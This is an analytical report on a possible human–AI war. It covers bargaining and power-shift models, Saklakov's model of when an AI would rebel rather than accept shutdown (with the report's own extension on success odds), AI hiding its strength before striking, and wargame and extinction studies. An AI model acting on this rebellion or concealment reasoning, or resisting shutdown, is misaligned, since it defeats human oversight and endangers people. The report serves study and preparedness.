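Two sides that agree about today's odds may still fight if they expect a power shift, which is a change over time in each side's chance of victory. The side that expects to grow weaker has a reason to start a preventive war while its chances are still good. The rising side may see this coming and attack first. Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. Some historians explain Germany's decisions in 1914 by its fear of a stronger Russia. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons.

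Suppose people and machines divide a new supply of resources in each of $T$ rounds. The machines have a 50 percent chance of winning a war in the first round and an 80 percent chance in any later round. The winner of a war gets everything from then on, but the war destroys 20 percent of each round's resources. In the later rounds, the machines give people only what they could expect from fighting, which is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ of each round's supply.

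If people fight at once, they can expect $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ per round, or $0.4T$ in all. If they keep the peace, the most that the machines can offer them is everything in the first round, and people then get 0.16 in each round after that. Fighting is better for people when

$$0.4\,T \;>\; 1 + 0.16\,(T-1),$$

which is true whenever $T$ is four or more.

| Rounds | People fight at once | People get everything in round one, then 0.16 per round |
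| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 2.44 |

Both sides know the odds exactly, and both would be better off with a promise from the machines to go on sharing generously. But once the machines were stronger, they would have no reason to keep that promise. With ten rounds, the machines would have to give people 2.56 rounds' worth of resources in the first round to make up for their later losses, but only one round's worth is available.

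The speed of the shift makes a large difference. If the machines' chance of winning rose from 50 to 80 percent in equal steps over the ten rounds, they could keep the peace by giving people 64 percent in the first round and a little less each time, down to 16 percent in the last. Goldstein cites a 1996 paper by Fearon, which argues more generally that rational opponents may be able to bargain through a gradual shift. Sudden shifts are more dangerous, and they also leave the declining side less time to find allies or build up its strength.

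Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power for three reasons. Their performance improves predictably as developers use more data and computing power. They sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly, so that a model fails a kind of task completely and a somewhat larger one succeeds. AI systems may also speed up AI research, which would produce better AI systems, and so on. Predictable improvement could be slow enough to bargain over, but the other two might not be. (A sudden jump on a test isn't necessarily a sudden jump in the chance of winning a war, which depends on many other things.)

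Humans and AI systems might be evenly matched only briefly. One reader of Goldstein's summary on LessWrong otherwise praised the paper but rejected its assumption that human-level ability covers a wide range. If that reader is right, AI systems might go from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful before anyone had negotiated anything.

The prospect of a shift in power also affects when a war would start. People who saw the shift coming would do better to attack well before parity, while their chances of winning were still much better than even. The machines would have an incentive to hide their growing strength and wait. A preventive war might therefore begin while people were still ahead, or thought they were.

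Some bargains would shift power. Whoever controlled the Golan Heights, which Israel captured in 1967, would have a military advantage in the next war, so neither side could safely give them up in exchange for peace. Goldstein thinks disputes over an AI's freedom to improve itself and people's ability to switch it off would be of this kind. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve would allow a limited power shift. But a limited shift is much easier to bargain over than a sudden one, as the example with equal steps shows. Slow improvement might be a workable compromise if people could inspect the machines to check that they were keeping to it.

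### When an AI would choose to fight

Saklakov studies the same decision without any bargaining. An AI can either keep working under human control or seize control for good. It earns one unit of reward for every step that it operates. Let $h$ be the chance that people shut it down at each step, $C$ the cost of rebelling, measured in steps' worth of reward, and $\delta$ the discount factor, which is how much the AI values the next step's reward compared with this one's. The expected values of the two choices are

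$$V_{\text{cooperate}} = \frac{1}{1-\delta(1-h)}, \qquad V_{\text{rebel}} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} - C.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown, the two values are equal when the AI would lose about 49 steps' reward by rebelling, as in the example at the start of this report. A less patient AI would accept much smaller losses. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent risk of shutdown, the most it would accept is 3.74 steps' reward. At a 1 percent risk, an AI with a discount factor below about 0.91 would not rebel even if it lost nothing by rebelling.

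The following extension, which is this report's own calculation, drops Saklakov's assumption that rebellion always succeeds. Let $q$ be the probability that rebellion succeeds, and suppose that failure means permanent shutdown and that the AI pays the cost either way. Rebellion is then worthwhile only if

$$q\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} - C \;>\; \frac{1}{1-\delta(1-h)}.$$

With the same discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown, $q$ must exceed about 51 percent if rebellion costs nothing, and 61 percent if it costs ten steps' reward. It is a coincidence that the first figure is so close to even odds. The threshold depends heavily on how likely people are to shut the AI down:

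| Risk of shutdown per step | Chance of success needed, no cost | Chance needed, cost of 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% | never worthwhile |
| 1% | 51% | 61% |
| 2% | 34% | 44% |
| 5% | 17% | 27% |

An AI that expects people to shut it down soon has little to lose, so it may rebel even though it will probably fail. Humans would probably win a war that began this way. If people threatened every AI system with shutdown, they might face more rebellions and win most of them.

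Saklakov's calculation treats the choice as now or never, because an AI already certain of success gains nothing by waiting. Waiting can be worthwhile when the chance of success is growing. If there is no cost and a 1 percent risk of shutdown, an AI with a 60 percent chance of success today can expect about 59 steps' reward from rebelling now. If its chance would rise to 80 percent in ten steps, it can expect about 74 steps' reward from cooperating until then, even allowing for the risk that people shut it down first.

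Saklakov then adds that if the AI loses nothing by rebelling, people who know this will try to shut it down first, so no stable peace is possible. If the AI would lose by rebelling, peace can last, but only if people know that. Otherwise, they might attack an AI that never intended to fight.

Once success is uncertain, people also have to know what the AI thinks its chances are, because an AI that wrongly believes it has a 70 percent chance will act on that belief. Saklakov points out that an advanced AI's best plan could be too hard to compute, so people may be unable to verify that it has no reason to rebel. An overseer who isn't sure may raise the risk of shutdown as a precaution, which makes rebellion worthwhile for the AI at lower odds of success.

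### Why a war might become total

If the sides do fight, they may still want to limit the damage. Goldstein describes this as a game in which each side chooses limited or total war:

| | Machines fight a total war | Machines fight a limited war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People fight a total war | 0.1 each | people 0.3, machines 0 |
| People fight a limited war | people 0, machines 0.3 | 0.4 each |

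Both sides do best if both show restraint, but restraint is disastrous against an opponent who shows none. With these payoffs, each side should limit its attacks only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Thomas Schelling argued that opponents reach this kind of understanding through focal points, solutions that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. For example, if people are offered a prize for all choosing the same positive number without communicating, they tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline can be a focal point because it is an obvious place for an army to stop, and crossing it clearly breaks the understanding. The distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point too.

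Many focal points depend on symmetry. Each side spares the other's civilians partly because it has civilians of its own. Goldstein argues that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, so humans would have no comparable targets to spare in return. Data centers may be in human cities, which would make them hard to attack without killing people. Even a tit-for-tat rule requires some way of deciding which actions are equivalent.

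He probably underestimates how much the two sides would have in common. AI systems that learned from human writing would know about the Geneva Conventions and the taboo on nuclear weapons, and they could suggest new limits in plain language. Both sides would need electricity, so each might spare power stations if the other did. A limit needs to be obvious to both sides, but it doesn't need a long history. Verification would be harder, because people can see whether an army has crossed a river but might not be able to tell whether an AI system that claimed to be a civilian was helping with the war.

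The danger of total war also makes settling beforehand more attractive. In Goldstein's table, total war destroys 80 percent of the value at stake, leaving the two sides only 0.2 between them. At even odds, both sides would do better with any split from 0.1 to 0.9 than by fighting. In the power-shift example, people would prefer war only if there were at least seventeen rounds, instead of four. A lack of focal points would therefore make a war much worse if it happened, but might also make it less likely, provided both sides expected the destruction. A side that hoped to win with a single surprise attack would not be deterred.

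### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreement about the odds, Goldstein recommends better tests of military ability, more research into how AI systems work internally, wargames, and AI systems that analyze evidence much as humans do. The earlier example suggests that people who could identify strong machines would make them a better offer, but only if they believed the test results. But tests could be dangerous if each side kept its results secret, because each would then have more private knowledge than before.

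Goldstein would prevent power shifts by limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems. This directly addresses the most dangerous kind of shift, but rival companies and governments would have to accept the same limits. AI systems might also resist, since the limits would keep them permanently weaker than they could be.

He proposes supplying the missing focal points with a clear division between civilian and military AI systems, and perhaps a physical territory for AI systems, with a border that both sides could recognize. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that governments publish "price lists" of what an enemy would lose for each kind of attack. A list might match each human city with a particular computing cluster. Giving AI systems a territory would itself cause a power shift, because they could build power stations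 and factories there.

Goldstein also proposes making it harder for AI systems to act together, by building them in many different ways and giving each a strong loyalty to an existing country. But if they couldn't act together, they might not be able to negotiate together either. Another reader of Goldstein's summary doubted that there would be a unified human side or a unified AI side. If so, a settlement with one group of AI systems might not bind the rest. Goldstein's last proposal is to give AI systems a democratic government or a place in existing democracies. It rests on the finding that democracies almost never fight each other. Those democracies all had human voters, who may vote against wars because they could die in them.

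### Property and contracts for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein look for a way out of the prisoner's dilemma in which people and AI systems both attack. They think threats of legal punishment wouldn't deter a misaligned AI, because it already expects people to switch it off or change its goals. They also reject a simple promise of peace, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to enforce it.

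One option is to give AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, while people continue to make them work. In one example, an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a mutual attack, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But every gain for the AI is a loss for people, so people would be tempted to break their promise, and the AI would know it. The arrangement also depends on the payoffs. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no level of protection would work, because the AI would need at least 1,000 and people at least 3,000, which adds up to 4,000.

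Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. In their model, every exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges both have earned more than the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would bring.

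This calculation has a serious gap because either side can still attack after any exchange, so the incentive to keep the peace depends on the trade still to come rather than the trade already done. If both sides knew which exchange would be the last, each would want to attack before the other did. The same reasoning would then apply to each earlier exchange, back to the first, much as it does in the centipede game.

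Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, which can make any number of exchanges insufficient. They suggest that adding it would generally just require more exchanges, but with Saklakov's discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of payments of 3 is worth only 300. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the discount factor would have to exceed 0.9994, or each exchange would have to be worth more than 50. The payoffs are only illustrative, so trade might still keep the peace, but its gains have to be large compared with what an attacker could seize.

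The power-shift example suggests how large the gains from trade would have to be. By waiting, people give up 0.4 per round and get 0.16 in every later round. In a long relationship, trade would have to bring them about 0.24 per round to make up the difference, which is nearly a quarter of all the disputed resources. They would also have to keep those gains once the machines were stronger.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities that found less conflict between Hindus and Muslims where the two groups had long traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these findings may not apply to AI systems, which, unlike the people studied, might be able to copy themselves and expect to become many times more capable within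 a few years.

Trade would also stop protecting people if they had nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that whether trade protects people depends on what the machines lack. Machines short of chips might pay people to look after their servers, because people don't need AI chips to live. Machines short of energy would have a reason to take it from people, since people use energy too.

The rights could also make AI systems more dangerous by helping them become rich enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein reply that, for moderately powerful systems, conflict is almost certain without the rights, so at worst the rights would only delay it. But they accept that delay could harm people if AI systems used the time to become unbeatable. They would therefore forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human supervision, and would deny them rights to privacy and unlimited copying. They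 also suggest an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if people were about to lose. This would increase AI systems' losses from war much more than people's.

They recommend granting the rights early, before AI systems become dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate. Some people worry that the rights would be hard to take back, and they answer that people would quickly override the rights after a serious attack by AI systems. That may be true, but it weakens the main argument, because an AI has less reason to rely on property and contracts if it expects people to cancel them as soon as another AI frightens the public.

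## Scenario exercises and what they can show

Formulas for the odds of a war need figures that nobody has, and they leave out what people would decide in a crisis. Researchers can study those decisions through scenario exercises, which either describe an invented conflict in detail or have people act it out. In every exercise, someone has to decide what the machines can do, and that choice often determines the result in advance.

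In a written scenario, the writer decides everything. Karnofsky assumed that there were 300 million copies of his AI systems and that they were willing to cooperate, and most of his conclusion follows from those assumptions. In a tabletop exercise, participants spend a few hours discussing how to respond to an invented crisis in which the scriptwriter has already decided what the machines have done. In a rule-based wargame, rival teams act against each other. The designers set what each team may try, and an umpire or a die roll determines whether it works. In a simulation with language models, a model makes a team's decisions, so the result depends on the model's training and instructions as well as on the situation and options the researchers wrote.

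### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" series consists of two-hour tabletop exercises. In October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven reported that his team had run 52 sessions in about a year, each with one of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. That is about 13 people per session. He describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

The first published results, in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), came from six runs of a scenario about a race between countries. Players learn that China has decided to spend 200 billion dollars on reaching AGI within twelve months. Then an American company claims to have reached it already and asks the US government for support. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who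 worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. The players' advice depended heavily on beliefs about AGI that the exercise could not test.

In a later scenario, AI is a tool for making weapons rather than an opponent. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, who had to respond to a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Several governments and other groups were racing to get similar weapons. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a hostile AI that used a virus as a weapon.

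### The Robot Insurgency

The Robot Insurgency scenario comes closer to a war between people and AI systems. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, but only one of the twelve people in the third group had.

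The participants acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The crisis was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players do not know who is responsible. In all four runs they argued about this, because the responses they favored were incompatible:

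| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored |
| --- | --- |
| China | treat the attack as an act of war and act first to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | build a broad international coalition, if possible with China in it |
| A rogue AI | work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

The United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for China's help at the same time. A rogue AI that wanted to divide its opponents might therefore only need to make its attack look like it came from China.

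The players found some steps that made sense no matter who was responsible. They could strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots. All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but they doubted that the government could, because it did not know which systems were most at risk and would need the cooperation of the companies that made and ran them, including some abroad.

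The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. Nobody knows what they want, and they do not communicate.

Every group now wanted to attack the agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Every group also wanted to cooperate with other countries, including China, and thought a private channel to Beijing should exist before any such crisis. They worried that other states might take advantage of the chaos. In two runs, the players discussed what ordinary people should do. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed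 to recover.

Smith and colleagues concluded that the government must be able to identify an attacker quickly, and that most preparation has to happen before a crisis. The players prioritized a way to analyze unfamiliar AI systems fast, sturdier infrastructure with backups, and a detailed plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. Because the rogue agents had spread so far, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

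That last judgment is weak evidence about who would win a real war, because RAND's script had put the agents everywhere. RAND had also written both turns in advance, so nothing the players recommended in the first turn could have prevented the spread in the second. Nobody played the agents, and they never reacted to anything the committee did. The exercise tests how people would respond to an attack by AI systems, but it doesn't simulate a war through to a winner.

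The agents' silence also made bargaining impossible. In models of war as failed bargaining, each side knows roughly what the other is asking for. The players had nobody to make an offer to, and they asked for research on what a rogue AI might want and how to communicate with it. A version in which the agents made a demand would probably lead to very different discussions.

### Rival teams in Intelligence Rising

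Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which players act against each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects what three of its facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep either choice secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for budget, military power, cyber power and political influence.

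None of the teams plays an AI. The designers set the order in which AI abilities become available in advance, ending with AGI or something equally transformative. When a team deploys such a system, the facilitator uses judgment and a roll of the dice to decide whether it is safe. If it is not, the story ends badly. The game therefore stops at about the point where a human–AI war might begin.

The games are more informative about what state humans might be in when such a conflict began. Companies usually sided with their own governments, and the two blocs stole each other's AI secrets. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same turn. When one bloc was clearly ahead, the other frequently attacked to stop it, and players used nuclear weapons in a few games. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, someone often cheated. If real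 governments behaved like this, an AI in revolt might face people who were already fighting each other. It might also face rival AI systems.

Players who ran companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important AI safety was, but neglected it themselves in the final turns. In almost every game, facilitators explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team delayed because of immediate safety concerns, although many players worked on AI or were training to. Some teams agreed to pause development earlier in the game, which often led to better endings.

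The facilitators acknowledge their biases. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, decided what happened in it and wrote up the lessons. They had filled in the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied more on memory for the others. Most of the games took place in Europe or the United States, and the facilitators doubt that players' confident portrayals of foreign governments were accurate. Players usually made the Chinese government at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, which may reflect their assumptions about China more than the government's actual behavior.

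The designers had made AI progress in the game faster than they expected in reality, partly to shake players' confidence in slow progress. By 2024 they thought the faster pace had been closer to the truth than their original expectation. They could judge this only by watching real AI progress, because a game can't show whether its assumptions are right.

### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's 2025 study of human extinction tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis by finding such a scenario. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, and left open whether it would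 try. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) described the study as a set of wargame simulations, but it had no players.

This gives the analysts less freedom than a tabletop script does. They could imagine an AI with control of every nuclear weapon on Earth, but they could not give the weapons more explosive power than they have. The team examined three routes:

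- Nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.
- Disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves.
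- Climate. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, since people could move toward the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, could leave nowhere habitable.

The team therefore could not rule out extinction, though it thought each route would be immensely difficult and that extinction could not happen by accident. To succeed, the AI would have to intend it, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running after society collapsed.

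Some of the abilities needed to kill everyone would also matter in an ordinary war, particularly keeping power stations running without human workers. But an AI could win without killing everyone. It would have won if it could impose its terms on eight billion living people, and almost certainly if it had killed 99.99 percent of them. The study shows that human extinction would be very hard to bring about, but it does not establish how likely the other outcomes are.

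*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer, argues that an AI would take control first and kill people afterwards. The AI could order some people to kill the others, and it would have billions of years to finish. This is a good objection to the idea that people are safe because they are hard to kill all at once. But the argument assumes that the AI has already won, so it doesn't help estimate whether an AI would win.

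### Experts and language models in the same wargame

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) also compared how people and AI systems behave in the same wargame. The largest part of the study involved 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The scenario was a crisis near the Taiwan Strait in 2026, involving an American aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. Each team advised the US president in two moves. First it chose rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Then the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, whatever the team had advised, and the team had to plan what to do next.

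The researchers randomly varied whether teams were told the weapon was accurate, whether the crews were well trained, and whether China escalated or tried to keep things as they were. There were 21 possible actions over the two moves, from diplomacy to an invasion.

Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then went through the same scenario in separate simulations. A single copy of a model wrote a six-person team's whole discussion and made the team's choices. In each setup, ten invented teams played eight versions of the scenario, for a total of 80 games. People and models never played against each other, so the study cannot show which would win.

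The choices looked similar overall. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. This standard is loose, since a rough calculation suggests that with 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily pass for a match. Even so, the more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions.

Some of the differences concerned escalation. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis, it became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. The models were also less likely than people to stay calm after a calm first move:

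| Player | Chance of aggression in the second move after an aggressive first move | Chance after a de-escalatory first move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

The simulated discussions were poor. Players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no statistically significant difference to what the team did.

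All three models are now old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to hold better discussions, so the exact percentages are unlikely to apply to the systems of 2026. The design is still useful because anyone could repeat it with new models and see which differences remain.

### Could a model play the machine side?

Lamparth and colleagues asked their models to imitate human experts. Playing the AI side in an exercise is almost the opposite task, because in a war that side would have its own goals and would be trying to win.

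Researchers could tell a model to play an AI that wants to escape human control, but the model was trained on many stories about rogue AI and might act out one of those instead of doing what would work best. The instruction may also have little effect, since the result with the pacifists and sociopaths suggests that even an extreme change of character does not affect a team's choices. Newer models might follow such instructions better, but researchers would have to check this before relying on one.

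A model's abilities are also uneven. It might plan a cyberattack better than the human team but lose track of its supply lines, and then the exercise would no longer be between equals. And if it has to choose from a list of 21 actions, it can't surprise anyone with an action that isn't on the list.

When people play the machine side, both sides have roughly the same ability, as the question requires, but the people playing the machines will think of human strategies. A sensible compromise would be to have people play both sides in most games, have a model play the machine side in some, and look for moves that only the model makes. The behavior of AI systems in real contests and incidents is probably better evidence of how their strategies differ from human ones than any role-play.

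### Designing a contest between equals

An exercise about comparable sides should first make them equal and then add differences one at a time. Suppose two teams of people play a war between humans and AI systems. Both teams get equally long briefings, the same planning time, the same number of orders per turn and, if they have secrets, the same number of secrets. An umpire judges the orders without knowing which side sent them.

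The teams play twice and swap sides in between. Let $r$ be the advantage of playing the machine side, measured in points, and let $s$ be how much better team X is than team Y. If X plays the machines first, the machine side should finish ahead by $r+s$ in the first game and by $r-s$ in the second, apart from luck. If the machines win the first game by 5 points and lose the second by 1, then

$$r = \frac{5 + (-1)}{2} = 2, \qquad s = \frac{5-(-1)}{2} = 3.$$

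The machine role is worth 2 points, and team X is 3 points better than its opponent. After a single game, an observer might have credited all 5 points to the machines. Players also learn from the first game, so the second should use a new map or a different starting crisis.

In the first set of games, the two sides differ only in name, so they should win about equally often. If the side called "AI" wins far more, the name is affecting how people play, or the umpire can guess which side is which.

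The designer then adds one advantage or weakness. The machines might give orders twice per turn to represent faster thinking, or recover lost units to represent copying. In another set of games, the human side might control the machines' electricity. RAND plans similar changes for later runs of the Robot Insurgency, in which the players can identify the attacker quickly or have better-protected infrastructure.

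Measuring the effect of a single factor takes many games. Suppose the machine side wins 20 of 40 games when the sides are identical, and 26 of 40 when it gives orders twice per turn. If speed made no difference, luck would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in five. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real increase of 15 percentage points, a designer would need about 170 games of each type. Testing speed, copying and electricity separately, along with the identical case, would take 680 games, or about 13 years at RAND's pace of 52 sessions a year.

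Mixing the conditions is more efficient than testing each difference separately. Three differences, each present or absent, give eight combinations. If each combination gets 43 games, every difference is present in half of the 344 games, which is enough to measure its average effect about as precisely as separate tests would. The mixed design may also reveal that some advantages work only together. For example, copying may help the AI side little if people can turn off the power.

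Researchers could have language models play thousands of such games at low cost to find out which rules matter. People could then play the most interesting versions.

The designer should also let games end without a winner. An umpire who must name a winner will never report a stalemate, and a game that stops after ten turns will produce more stalemates than one that continues for thirty. It is better to record whether either side could impose its terms at the end, and how much of each side was left.

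### Why the frequencies are not probabilities

Even this design would not show how likely machines are to win a real war. Suppose the machines win a wargame if their cyberattack on the power grid succeeds and lose if it fails. If one designer has the attack succeed on a roll of 3 or more on a six-sided die, the machines will win about 67 percent of a thousand games. If another designer requires a 5 or more, they will win about 33 percent. More games would make both figures more precise, but no closer to the real chance that such an attack would succeed.

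Real exercises have the same problem in a less obvious form. Giving the machines two orders per turn is a guess about how much fast thinking is worth in a war, and every game that uses the rule relies on the same guess. The results also depend on the players, who are not the people who would make the decisions in a real war and whose bad choices don't kill anyone.

Exercises are much better at finding possibilities and overlooked decisions, and a single game can be enough to do this. In the second turn of the Robot Insurgency, every group recommended measures that required large-scale coordination with companies and other countries. Smith and colleagues record only one group pointing out that the AI agents had probably compromised the telecommunications needed for that coordination. This observation is valuable however unlikely the scenario is. Repeating an exercise also helps. If each group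 has a one in four chance of noticing a problem like this, there is a 68 percent chance that it will come up at least once in four runs and a 94 percent chance in ten.

Counting results can still be useful. Comparing two versions of the same game can show which assumptions the result depends on, even if both versions are wrong in the same way. Counting also makes disagreements more specific. A critic who thinks the power grid is safer than the designer assumed can change the die roll and play again, which is harder to do with an argument in an essay.

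Some results are lopsided enough to take seriously. In Intelligence Rising, no players delayed when they had to decide whether to deploy. If all 43 games had reached that decision, and the games were independent, this would suggest that similar players would delay less than about 7 percent of the time. Real executives might be more cautious than players in a game, since their own lives would be at stake. But anyone who expects human caution to prevent a war with AI systems should be able to explain why so many well-informed players showed so little of it at the last moment.

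## Evidence from contests between people and machines

People and machines have competed against each other for decades, with both sides trying to win. In the Taiwan wargame, by contrast, people and language models never played each other. Most of the contests are games, so they can't establish who would win a war, but they show how long the two sides stayed close in ability and how much the results depended on the conditions of play.

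### Chess from 1996 to 2006

Chess programs began to beat strong players in the late 1980s. In February 1996 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played six games in Philadelphia against Deep Blue, a supercomputer that IBM had built for chess. He lost the first game but won the match. IBM upgraded the machine, and the two met again in New York in May 1997. After five games the score was level. Kasparov lost the sixth and final game in 19 moves, in little more than an hour, which gave Deep Blue the match.

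| Date | Match | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 1996 | Kasparov v. Deep Blue | Kasparov won 4–2 |
| May 1997 | Kasparov v. Deep Blue | Deep Blue won 3½–2½ |
| October 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik v. Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| January–February 2003 | Kasparov v. Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| November 2003 | Kasparov v. X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| November–December 2006 | Kramnik v. Deep Fritz | Deep Fritz won 4–2 |

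The famous 1997 match between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue is poor evidence that the machine was stronger. Kasparov had good positions in all three games he drew. IBM's team could study his whole career and adjust the program between games, while he had seen no games by the upgraded machine before the match. IBM then retired Deep Blue, so there was no third match.

The three drawn matches are better evidence of parity. The machines were commercial programs on ordinary hardware, and Kramnik had a copy of Deep Fritz to practice against. People and programs each won four of the 18 games, and the other ten were drawn. Some luck was involved, since even equally strong players who drew that often would tie all three matches only about 1.5 percent of the time. Eighteen games are also too few to prove equality. The same total would be unsurprising if one side would average anywhere from 35 to 65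 percent of the points over many games.

Kramnik and the program finished their match level on points but were good at different things, so a game's result depended a lot on which kind of position came up. Kramnik won the second and third games by playing quietly for long-term advantages, which lay too far ahead for the program's search to find. He lost the fifth through a blunder. In the sixth he gave up a piece to launch an attack, which is risky against a computer because computers defend so accurately, and he lost again. The result of a war between sides that were equal only on average could similarly depend on which kinds of situation came up.

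Machines overtook the best players soon afterwards. In 2005 a machine called Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top players, by 5½–½. The next year Kramnik, by then undisputed world champion, failed to win a game against Deep Fritz and once overlooked a checkmate in one move. The conditions favored him, since he again had the program before the match and could see its prepared openings during play. Nobody has staged a major match on even terms since, and programs that run on a phone can now beat the best players.

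### How quickly Go passed through parity

People and programs were closely matched for nearly eleven years in chess, counting from the first match with Deep Blue to Kramnik's defeat, but for a few months at most in the board game Go. Until 2015, champions generally beat Go programs with ease. That October, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won all five games against Fan Hui, the European champion, becoming the first program to beat a professional without a handicap (Fortune, 2016). Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

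The Elo rating system, which chess players use to compare strength, helps explain the difference. A player rated $D$ points above an opponent can expect to score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

points per game, where a draw counts as half. (This is the second contest success function described earlier, the one that uses the difference between two strengths.) Suppose we call two players close when the weaker one can expect at least a quarter of the points. They are then at most 191 rating points apart, so a machine that is overtaking people has to gain about 382 points to get from one edge of this range to the other.

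A program that gained 40 points a year would take nine and a half years to cross this range. By DeepMind's own ratings, AlphaGo gained about 600 points in the five months between its matches with Fan and Lee. At that pace, it would have crossed the range in little more than three months. The ratings come partly from games between programs, which may exaggerate the gain against people, but even at half that pace AlphaGo would have taken only about half a year.

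Judging by the two games, how long people and AI systems would stay comparable in a war depends mostly on how fast the machines are improving when they catch up. The figures for Go suggest that the period could be short. But a war draws on many abilities, and machines might overtake people in some of them decades before others. That could prolong parity, or at least make it hard to say when it began.

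### A handicap can restore a close contest

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, two games to one. He started with two extra stones on the board, a handicap worth about 18 points. Shin said beforehand that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and that three stones would give him the advantage. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had thought that as many as six stones might be necessary.

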